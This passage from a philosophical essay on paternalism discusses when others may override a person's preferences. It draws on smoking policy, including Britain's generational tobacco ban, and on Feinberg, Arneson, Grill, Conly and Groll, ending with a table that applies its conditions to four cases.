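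But saying yes to a survey is easy, and respondents don't have to rank stopping against what they would have to go through. Someone may want to have quit without being willing to spend a month irritable and sleepless. The political philosopher Johannes Kniess (2024), in *Shaping people's preferences*, adds that smokers may give the answer they think is socially acceptable. Even a sincere wish to stop may partly result from high taxes and public disapproval. If so, a government that cites the wish to justify the taxes is relying on a preference it helped to create. Smokers can also want to quit and still want the government to leave them alone.

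An offer with money at stake gives better evidence. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial in the Philippines in which a bank offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account. They would deposit their own money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. The bank would return the money if they passed and give it to charity if they failed.

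Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed up. After six months, smokers who received the offer, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers in a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on those who declined it, it led about 27 per cent (3 ÷ 11) of those who signed up to stop smoking.

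A contented smoker who expected to go on smoking would have no reason to sign, because he would lose his savings. A signature is therefore much stronger evidence of wanting to stop than a survey answer. A refusal is weaker evidence of wanting to smoke, because some of the 89 per cent who declined may have had no money to spare or may have distrusted the bank. Others may have wanted to quit but expected to fail and lose their savings.

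Like Pettigrew's app, the contract lets smokers decide for themselves, before the craving comes, which of their preferences will have the advantage, so nobody has to guess who is reluctant. The sister can't offer her brother a contract while he is travelling, but she could ask herself whether he would have signed one. This is a harder test than whether he would like to quit, and a yes would give her a much better reason to leave the carton.

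### Before anyone wants to smoke

These arguments all concern people who already smoke, but Kniess thinks the strongest case for tobacco control concerns people who have not yet started. He defends *liberal neutrality*, the view that governments should not promote any particular conception of the good. Campaigns to make smoking socially unacceptable, or to end it altogether, seem to violate this principle because they try to get rid of a preference, not just help people satisfy the ones they have.

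Kniess replies that governments can't avoid shaping preferences, much as Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't. If a government does nothing, others will shape them instead. Tobacco companies have spent heavily on doing so, for example by associating cigarettes with daring for boys and with empowerment for girls. Someone who objects to a health campaign because people should form their own preferences has the same reason to object to tobacco advertising.

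Kniess argues that governments can stay neutral if they protect *generic goods*, such as health, wealth and liberty, which are useful for almost any plan of life. A painter and a priest both need healthy lungs, so an official can discourage smoking without claiming that a long, careful life is better than a short, enjoyable one. But freedom of choice is a generic good too, so Kniess doesn't think protecting health is enough to justify a policy. Officials also have to consider how much freedom it removes, how central the preference is to people's lives, and whether they are persuading people or forcing them.

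This weighing gives different results for a man who has smoked for thirty years and a child of five. The man would lose something he enjoys, perhaps along with the company of other smokers, and he would face withdrawal. A campaign that treats smokers as disgusting may also damage his self-respect. The child loses an option she has never wanted. If she never comes to want it, she will have no craving to overcome, and nobody will have overridden a preference of hers. Stopping a preference from forming therefore avoids most of what makes it bad to frustrate an existing one.

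Acting before a preference forms is not enough to justify preventing it. Otherwise governments would be free to stop children from ever wanting to pray or climb mountains. Kniess's question about how central a preference is helps distinguish these cases from smoking. Religion is often central to a believer's life, and climbing can be central to a mountaineer's, but few people organise their lives around cigarettes. This is a claim about what people in fact care about, so an official can accept it without deciding whether mountaineering is worthwhile.

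Some people in a future without cigarettes would have enjoyed smoking, but Kniess expects them to be a small minority, like the people who now regret that they can't legally fight duels. Most smokers start as children or teenagers, too young for anyone to assume that they gave informed consent, and many come to regret it. Few adults start. He cites a New Zealand study in which the rate of starting was 3.1 per cent among people aged 20 to 24, 1.4 per cent among those aged 25 to 34, and under 1 per cent at older ages.

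Britain has now adopted a policy of this kind. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's announcement, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). The Act makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The ban will begin on 1 January 2027 and will still apply to these people after they turn 18, according to the NHS web page *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, since updated). It will also be an offence for an adult to buy tobacco for them, so the sister would be breaking the law by bringing her brother the carton if he were young enough.

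The oldest people the ban covers turn 18 on the day it begins, and people born earlier can go on buying cigarettes, so no one loses a legal right to buy them. This largely answers the complaint a contented smoker could make against an outright ban, and it means the policy doesn't depend on any claim about what he truly prefers.

A date of birth only roughly separates people who want to smoke from people who don't yet. Some seventeen-year-olds already smoke, so the ban will frustrate their preference as well as preventing others from forming one. It will also treat similar adults differently. In 2050 a shopkeeper will be able to sell cigarettes to a man born in December 2008 but not to his neighbour born a month later. Kniess's argument supports the cut-off because of its effect on whole generations. But if the neighbour is one of the few who would have liked to start at forty-one, he can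 still object that the ban has not protected him from anything.

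## When a preference may be overridden

Someone *overrides* a person's preference by deciding against it while believing that the person has it. The neighbour wants cigarettes at forty-one, but the law stops him from buying them. The sister does something similar on a smaller scale if she is sure that her brother wants the carton but leaves it on the shelf. Philosophers have proposed four conditions that might make overriding permissible: the preference harms other people, it isn't voluntary, it conflicts with the person's own deeper values, or acting on it would bring a grave or irreversible loss. Most of their arguments concern coercion by the state, so they don't automatically apply to the sister's decision.

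### Harm to other people

Hardly anyone disputes the condition about harm to others. Joel Feinberg, who published four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law in the 1980s, built his liberalism around it. According to Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that a good reason for making something a crime is that it wrongfully harms or offends people who haven't consented to it. The only other reason he accepted was to prevent people from harming themselves when they haven't really chosen to.

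Most of what people do affects somebody else, so a law that protects people from themselves can usually be defended as protecting others. Arneson discusses laws that make walkers wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg defended such laws without appealing to the good of walkers who knowingly run the risk. He argued that some walkers would wear dull clothes without thinking, that treating the wounded would cost public hospitals money, and that a hunter who shot someone would suffer for it. Arneson then imagines that every walker knows the danger and has insurance, and that accidents don't trouble the hunters. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible, so he concludes that the walkers' own safety is enough to justify it.

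The sister can apply the same check to herself. Her brother's smoking might bother his neighbours, cost the health service money and leave her grieving. If she would object just as strongly to a brother who smoked alone in his garden and paid for his own treatment, she is objecting for his own good, and she needs one of the other conditions to justify overriding his preference.

### Voluntariness

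A man sprinkles white poison on his dinner, thinking it is salt. Feinberg would let the law stop him, because he hasn't chosen to harm himself. But Feinberg thought that if the man knew it was poison and calmly chose to eat it, the man's own good could never be a reason for making his act a crime. Feinberg accepted *soft paternalism*, which protects people only from choices that are not voluntary enough, and rejected *hard paternalism*, which also protects competent adults from choices that are voluntary enough.

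Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, sets out Feinberg's standard. In a perfectly voluntary choice, the person is competent, nobody coerces or manipulates her, and she isn't mistaken, ignorant, agitated or short of time. Few choices are like that, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he set the threshold higher for greater risks and irreversible harm. A voluntary choice need not be reasonable, since a standard that required reasonableness would protect only people who needed no protection.

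Later regret also doesn't count under this standard. Arneson describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't. Feinberg would not ban cigarettes to protect their older selves because, in his view, the present self has authority over the whole life. Under Pettigrew's average, those older selves would get some weight.

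Grill objects that a highly voluntary choice can still be a disaster. He changes Mill's bridge example so that the person is calm, intelligent and well informed, but has misjudged how safe the bridge is. Feinberg could answer that death is so grave that even a small mistake makes the person's choice insufficiently voluntary. Grill thinks this answer helps but makes the wrong thing decisive. A carefully planned suicide is five times as risky as a game of Russian roulette in which one of five players dies, so on Feinberg's account we should demand less voluntariness from the players. Grill finds this absurd. He thinks we should ask what kind of liberty is at stake and how much it is worth.

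Arneson criticizes Feinberg's voluntariness standard from two sides. Someone who cares most about self-rule might protect every free choice by a competent adult, even a thoughtless one. A man who races his car on a foggy road may be acting in character and proud of it, and a country keeps its right to govern itself even when its economic policy rests on false beliefs. Someone who cares most about how people's lives go will point out that careful choices can ruin lives too. Feinberg has to resist both views, and Arneson doubts that the difference between a choice that is just voluntary enough and one that just isn't could matter so much.

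According to Grill, Feinberg wanted to keep people from suffering harm they have not truly chosen, which is a different aim from protecting freedom as such or promoting good lives. That aim explains why the man with the poison differs from the man who knows what he is eating, but not why a slight difference in voluntariness should ever be decisive.

Arneson also complains that the standard is unfair. Some people choose badly through no fault of their own, and they tend to have worse lives. A rule against hard paternalism mostly benefits people who choose well, and Arneson calls it "an ideology of the good choosers". If benefits to the worse off matter more, this is a reason to accept some hard paternalism. But officials have to decide who the bad choosers are. Disabled people and women in poor countries have often been wrongly counted among them, so the policy could also harm the people it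 is meant to help.

### A bar on certain reasons

Keeping somebody from harm normally counts in favour of an act. On Grill's reading of Feinberg's principle, however, a person's own good doesn't count at all in favour of an act that would limit her liberty when she is acting voluntarily enough. Grill later compares the principle to a filter in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons* (2015).

This is stronger than the everyday complaint that someone gave liberty too little weight, and it differs from ranking liberty above welfare. Saving one person from serious harm can matter more than saving another from slight harm, and protecting the second person can matter more than the first person's liberty. If liberty always ranked above a person's own good, these comparisons would be circular. The filter avoids this because it excludes the first person's good from consideration only when someone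 proposes to interfere with her.

Grill does not accept the principle he describes. One of his examples is a woman about to perform a dangerous stunt, fully aware of the risks. Say that her liberty counts for 10 against stopping her, the risk to a passer-by counts for 8 in favour, and the risk to her own health counts for 3. The reasons for stopping her add up to 11, so we should stop her. If we filter out the risk to her health, only the 8 remains, and we should let her go ahead. But she may agree that the risk to her health counts for 3, and disagree with us only about how much the passer-by matters. Counting her health at half its value would still let her go ahead, since 8 + 1.5 is less than 10.

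The filter also creates sudden jumps. Suppose two people attempt suicide, one whose choice is slightly below the threshold of voluntariness and one slightly above it. Under the filter, stopping the first would be clearly right and stopping the second clearly wrong, although the two cases are almost alike. The filter also doesn't explain how we treat teenagers. We weigh a thirteen-year-old's liberty against her good, and Grill sees no reason to stop weighing them when she becomes an adult, even if her liberty then counts for more.

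He suggests that antipaternalists could apply the filter by degrees, so that a person's good counts for less the more voluntary her choice is. This removes the jumps but not the problem with the stunt. A graded filter would also suit someone acting on a prediction, such as the sister, who has to estimate how voluntarily her brother smokes as well as whether he wants to. Under a sharp threshold, a small error in her estimate of voluntariness could reverse her decision.

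A more modest case for the filter is that people with power over others may be so bad at judging what is good for those others that they do better by ignoring the question. Grill's objections apply to the filter as a principle, not to its use as a practical rule. A regulator who has never met the people she regulates needs that rule more than a sister deciding for her sibling does.

### The person's own deeper values

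A horse threw Mr R., aged forty-two, at a competition. The fall paralysed him from the neck down, and he will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with his mind unimpaired, he told his wife that they should let him go, and asked to come off the ventilator. Two years earlier he had talked with her about this kind of accident and said that, because of her and the children, he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition.

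Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, imagines an intern who wants to refuse a request from a patient, Mr R., because it doesn't reflect the values he has long lived by. Ben-Moshe calls this *internal paternalism*. It judges Mr R. mistaken by the standard of his own true self, or of the self he would be if he were more coherent or could fully imagine his options. *External paternalism* uses somebody else's standard, as when a surgeon transfuses a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is false. Ben-Moshe thinks the internal kind is easier to justify, especially if the patient could recognise the standard as his own on reflection.

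Mr R. could object that he doesn't care what a better version of himself would say. If he doesn't want the ventilator, it may not comfort him that the doctor is enforcing values Mr R. used to hold. Ben-Moshe answers that a person who could deliberate his way to those values would endorse giving them authority. But nobody knows whether Mr R. could do this, and a doctor who is convinced that he could can easily dismiss each refusal as a sign that he hasn't thought enough.

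The evidence is weak on both sides, which favours waiting. Mr R. was guessing about a life he had never tried when he spoke to his wife, and he is now speaking during the worst week of his life. Ben-Moshe thinks that if Mr R. talks it through over an extended period and still prefers to die, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants. Ben-Moshe also wants the doctors to rely on people who know the patient well, keep deliberating with the patient, and watch for the influence of their own values. With these safeguards, the condition mainly justifies delay.

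It could justify more in the brother's case if he is a reluctant smoker, since he already wants to be rid of the craving and his sister may have heard him say so. If he is content to smoke, she would have to invent a deeper self who dislikes cigarettes.

### Grave or irreversible loss

Feinberg thinks the size of a loss matters only because a larger loss raises the standard of voluntariness a choice must meet. Arneson thinks the size of a loss can justify interference by itself. His example is Tom, a young man who wants to die because he didn't get a job he badly wanted, or his partner left him, or he missed the chance to adopt a particular rabbit. Tom is neither ill nor deceived, and he knows he would get over it. On Feinberg's view, Tom has a right to kill himself, and the law may not stop others from helping him. Arneson thinks a theory that implies this is badly wrong.

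Arneson explains the case by appealing to a duty to make something worthwhile of one's life, for oneself or for others. He compares a person to a steward of land, who may use it but not waste it. The duty weakens when life has little left to offer, so a dying patient who wants to escape great pain doesn't violate it. The duty is also vague, and Arneson would consider coercing only people who egregiously fail to meet it.

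Stopping Tom can be justified without this duty. He expects to feel differently soon, and he would lose only a week by being held back, rather than everything. That argument depends on his mood passing, so it doesn't justify overriding the choice of a woman who has refused insulin for years and understands that she may go blind.

Her case shows why a grave risk isn't enough to justify overriding a preference. Mountaineers, soldiers and martyrs risk their lives for things they value, and a rule that overrode every preference involving a grave risk would override many of those people care about most. Irreversibility doesn't always count in favour of interfering either, because interference can also be irreversible. A Jehovah's Witness who wakes after a forced transfusion can't undo it, and by his own standards it may be a greater loss than death.

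### Conly and the case for coercion

The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, thinks that all such cut-off points fail. If a seat-belt law is acceptable because it prevents death, she asks, why not a law against something that causes cancer thirty years later, or one that prevents brain damage or paralysis? She also finds no natural line between informed and uninformed people, or between voluntary and involuntary acts. She proposes instead to weigh a restriction's benefits against its drawbacks, including the resentment it causes.

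Conly begins with a man who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and who won't believe the person next to him who warns him. Nearly everyone would grab his arm. Conly argues that many ordinary decisions are like this, because psychologists have shown that people regularly choose poor means to their own goals. In her view, we value liberty because we think we are good at running our lives, but in some areas we aren't. She argues that education doesn't solve the problem, since a man can know the facts about smoking without fully taking them in. Higher prices help, but about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote. She therefore wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions, require people to save more and control how much they can borrow.

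Conly presents a ban on cigarettes as means paternalism, which helps people reach their own ultimate goals. That may be right for smokers who wish they had never started. But about a third of the American smokers surveyed in 2015 did not say that they wanted to stop, and a ban applies to them too. When a ban stops someone who is content to smoke, it replaces his ranking of pleasure and risk with the government's. Conly can say that the benefits to other smokers outweigh his loss, but then he bears that loss for their sake, and the ban does not help him reach a goal of his own.

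The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects to paternalism even when a ban would work perfectly. He thinks paternalism treats adults as unable to pursue their own good, and so denies their status as free and equal citizens. Conly replies that it isn't disrespectful to estimate people's abilities accurately and act accordingly. This seems right as far as moral status is concerned. Equal moral status means that everyone's life and interests deserve the same consideration, even if they are bad at choosing a pension. If judging that someone chooses badly lowered her moral status, people who do choose badly would already have less of it.

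Such a judgement can lower a person's social status, or how other people regard her. A rule that stopped only people on benefits from buying cigarettes would mark them as incompetent, and their neighbours might come to look down on them. A seat-belt law applies to everyone, including the politicians who pass it. The objection is therefore a good one against some paternalistic policies, particularly in societies with sharp class divisions.

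The reply also leaves open the question of authority. An accountant may correctly judge that her neighbour is mismanaging his savings, without insulting him, and still have no authority to move his money. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) argues that each competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts *solely* for their own good. Others may help only if they have permission, which they can often assume. On this view, paternalism is wrong because it is unauthorised, even when the paternalist is modest and correct. Groll doesn't claim that the right is absolute, so a large enough benefit might still justify infringing it.

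### Preferences that wrong others

A homeowner asks his neighbour to help keep families of another race from buying houses on their street. He has held this view for decades, it fits the rest of his character, and he is neither confused nor under pressure. The neighbour should obviously refuse, but philosophers disagree about whether his preference gave her any reason to help, even an outweighed one.

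On one view, the homeowner's preference has some weight but the family's claim to equal treatment has far more, since other considerations can outweigh the duty to help that Valdman describes. This keeps the account of respect simple, but it makes the family's protection depend on the total weight on each side. If each resident's wish to exclude them counted for 1 and their claim counted for 100, then 101 such residents would be enough to keep them out. A defender could set the family's claim so high that no number of residents could outweigh it, but that would amount to barring the preference outright.

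The other view is that the preference has no weight at all. Kant thought we should promote other people's ends as far as possible, unless those ends are immoral. The two views differ even where nobody would suffer. Suppose no family of another race is ever likely to look at a house on the street, and the homeowner would sleep better if his neighbour promised to help keep them out. If his preference has even a little weight, she has some reason to promise, which is hard to believe.

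Ronald Dworkin would count only preferences for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, which would exclude the homeowner's wish about where others may live. But this restriction would also exclude a wish that the family be made welcome, and the homeowner could get around it by saying that he just enjoys living on a certain kind of street. A rule that excludes preferences *because* they wrong people is better targeted.

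Grill means his arguments against barring reasons to apply generally, so they may count against this bar too. Preferences stop being wrongful somewhere between wanting to exclude a family and wanting neighbours who like the same music, and a sharp bar would produce another sudden jump at that point. Letting the bar work by degrees would remove the jump. The stunt example has no clear parallel here, though, because the filter in that case removed a reason that everyone involved could accept, the woman's own health, while this bar removes a reason that the family could never be expected to accept.

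The physician Michael Barilan takes a position between the two, arguing that competent people can claim only the freedom to be left alone in their immoral and irrational choices, not active support for them. This fits much of the homeowner's conduct. Nobody should force him to invite the family to dinner, but he can't expect help in avoiding them. It doesn't fit the exclusion itself, because he has no claim to be left alone while he keeps people out of a house they are entitled to buy.

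The no-claim view applies only to the man's preference. If he needs a lift to hospital, his neighbour still has the same reason to drive him as she would have to drive anyone else.

Prediction makes this kind of wrong easier to commit. An estate agent might guess that sellers on a street would prefer white buyers, and quietly show the houses only to them. No seller has asked for this, and some might be horrified. If the guess is right, the agent makes the preference harder to revise, because the residents never meet the neighbours who could have changed their minds. He should stop whether or not his guess is right.

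### Refusing, persuading, nudging and coercing

How strong a justification the sister needs depends on what she does. She could decline to buy the cigarettes, try to talk her brother out of smoking, hide the ashtrays and put chewing gum on the table, or lock him in.

If a man asks a woman to get him cigarettes, refusing needs less justification than other ways of overriding his preference, because he can still get them himself. Grill points out that Kant thought people should decide for themselves what makes them happy, but also that we may decline to give them things they have no right to demand. Feinberg's bar doesn't apply to this kind of refusal, so she may count the harm to his lungs as a reason.

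Groll thinks even a refusal can wrong someone. Fatima is losing her hearing but wants to go to a loud concert. Her friend Rob knows she will take his car whether or not he agrees, so he hides his keys. If he does this only for her good, without caring whether she would welcome it, Groll thinks he violates her right over her own good, although the keys are his. This seems too strict, because it lets Fatima's wishes limit the reasons for which Rob may keep his own car at home. But Groll allows that people in close relationships give each other some leeway. A brother who relies on his sister to fill his kitchen has probably given her some leeway over what goes in it.

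Persuasion needs slightly more justification than refusing, since it aims to change what he wants. But it works through his own judgement, and he can reject her arguments. The difference is small, and a lecture every evening might bother him more than an empty shelf. Lying is different, even when it looks like persuasion. In Arneson's example, someone exaggerates the dangers of smoking so that Sally won't take it up, which replaces her weighing of pleasure and risk with the liar's.

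Unlike persuasion, a nudge can bypass a person's judgement. Some people would rather make their own mistakes than be steered, and Pettigrew thinks Thaler and Sunstein's test can respect this if we ask them whether they are glad of the nudge as well as of the choice. Conly doubts that nudges are milder than bans. She argues that nudges don't respect people's reason, because they are manipulative, and don't guarantee the benefit, because people can still choose badly. An open ban is more honest than a hidden nudge, but a nudge still lets the brother ignore the chewing gum and smoke, which a locked door would not.

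Coercion needs the most justification because it removes an option or punishes people for taking it. Feinberg thought criminal punishment differed in kind from a tax because it condemns people as well as burdening them, and he accepted that governments may tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Conly replies that a tax high enough to stop people from smoking has the same effect as a ban. That is true for people who can't afford the tax, so as a tax rises, it needs a justification closer to the one for a ban.

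The order assumes that the person can go to someone else. If only one doctor can supply a drug that a patient needs, the doctor's refusal keeps the patient from getting it as surely as a law would, and it needs nearly as good a reason. The union official is in the same position as the doctor, because nobody else can enter Jayamma's claim before Friday.

### Governments, companies and friends

Even a mild nudge can be wrong for a particular person or body to use. Pettigrew thinks a government abuses its power if it shapes the aims of citizens who would not have settled on any particular aim themselves. This would be an abuse because citizens judge a government by their own aims, so a government that can alter those aims can make its citizens easier to please. For example, it could teach women to expect low wages and then report that they were satisfied with their pay.

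Kniess's point that governments can't avoid shaping preferences is a reason to reject a complete ban on influence, but it doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. Citizens can see a school curriculum, argue about it and vote against it, but they can't do any of this with a default that works because nobody notices it.

The argument is weak when applied to a friend. The sister can't fine her brother, she is one influence among dozens, and he influences her in return. She may still wrong him by deceiving him, but that would be an ordinary betrayal of trust.

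Companies vary in how much power they have over their customers. A café that puts fruit by the till has no more than a friend would. A tobacco firm that teaches girls to associate cigarettes with independence, or a platform that selects what most of a country reads, has a reach like a government's, makes money from the aims it creates, and faces no election. Its customers can leave, which citizens usually can't, but this protects them less once the company has changed what they want. If the abuse lies in using great power to change the standards by which others judge you, it doesn't matter much whether the power belongs to a state.

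### Four cases

The table applies the conditions to four people, assuming that the prediction of what each wants is correct.

| Preference | Wrongs others? | Voluntary enough? | Conflicts with deeper values? | Grave or irreversible loss? | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brother's, for cigarettes | Not if he smokes alone and pays with his own money | Probably, unless craving decides for him | Only if he is a reluctant smoker | Possibly, after many years | Decline to buy them and tell him why |
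| Jayamma's, for not claiming equal pay | Not clearly; the kiln's owner is responsible for the wage | Doubtful, because she had so few options | Nobody has been able to ask her | Lost wages, permanently if the deadline passes | Enter the claim and let her withdraw it |
| The patient's, for going without insulin | No | Yes, if she understands the consequences | Not if she has held the view for years | Yes, blindness and early death | Persuade her; whether to force her is disputed |
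| The homeowner's, for excluding neighbours by race | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, for the family that loses the house | Refuse, and use the law to stop him |

Only the homeowner's preference clearly justifies coercion, and the justification doesn't depend on what is good for him. Of the other three preferences, Jayamma's is the easiest to act against, although none of the conditions is clearly met. As long as she can safely withdraw the claim, the official can act on much weaker evidence than he would need if she couldn't reverse the decision.

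The philosophers disagree about the patient refusing insulin. Feinberg would not let the law force it on her if her choice met his very high standard for a fatal risk. Conly would first ask whether refusing is a poor means to the patient's own goals, and would have little objection if it served them. Arneson could consider force if she were throwing away a good life for nothing, but her reasons might well be better than Tom's. Her doctors would also have to force her every day for the rest of her life, a far greater interference than pulling a man back from a bridge.
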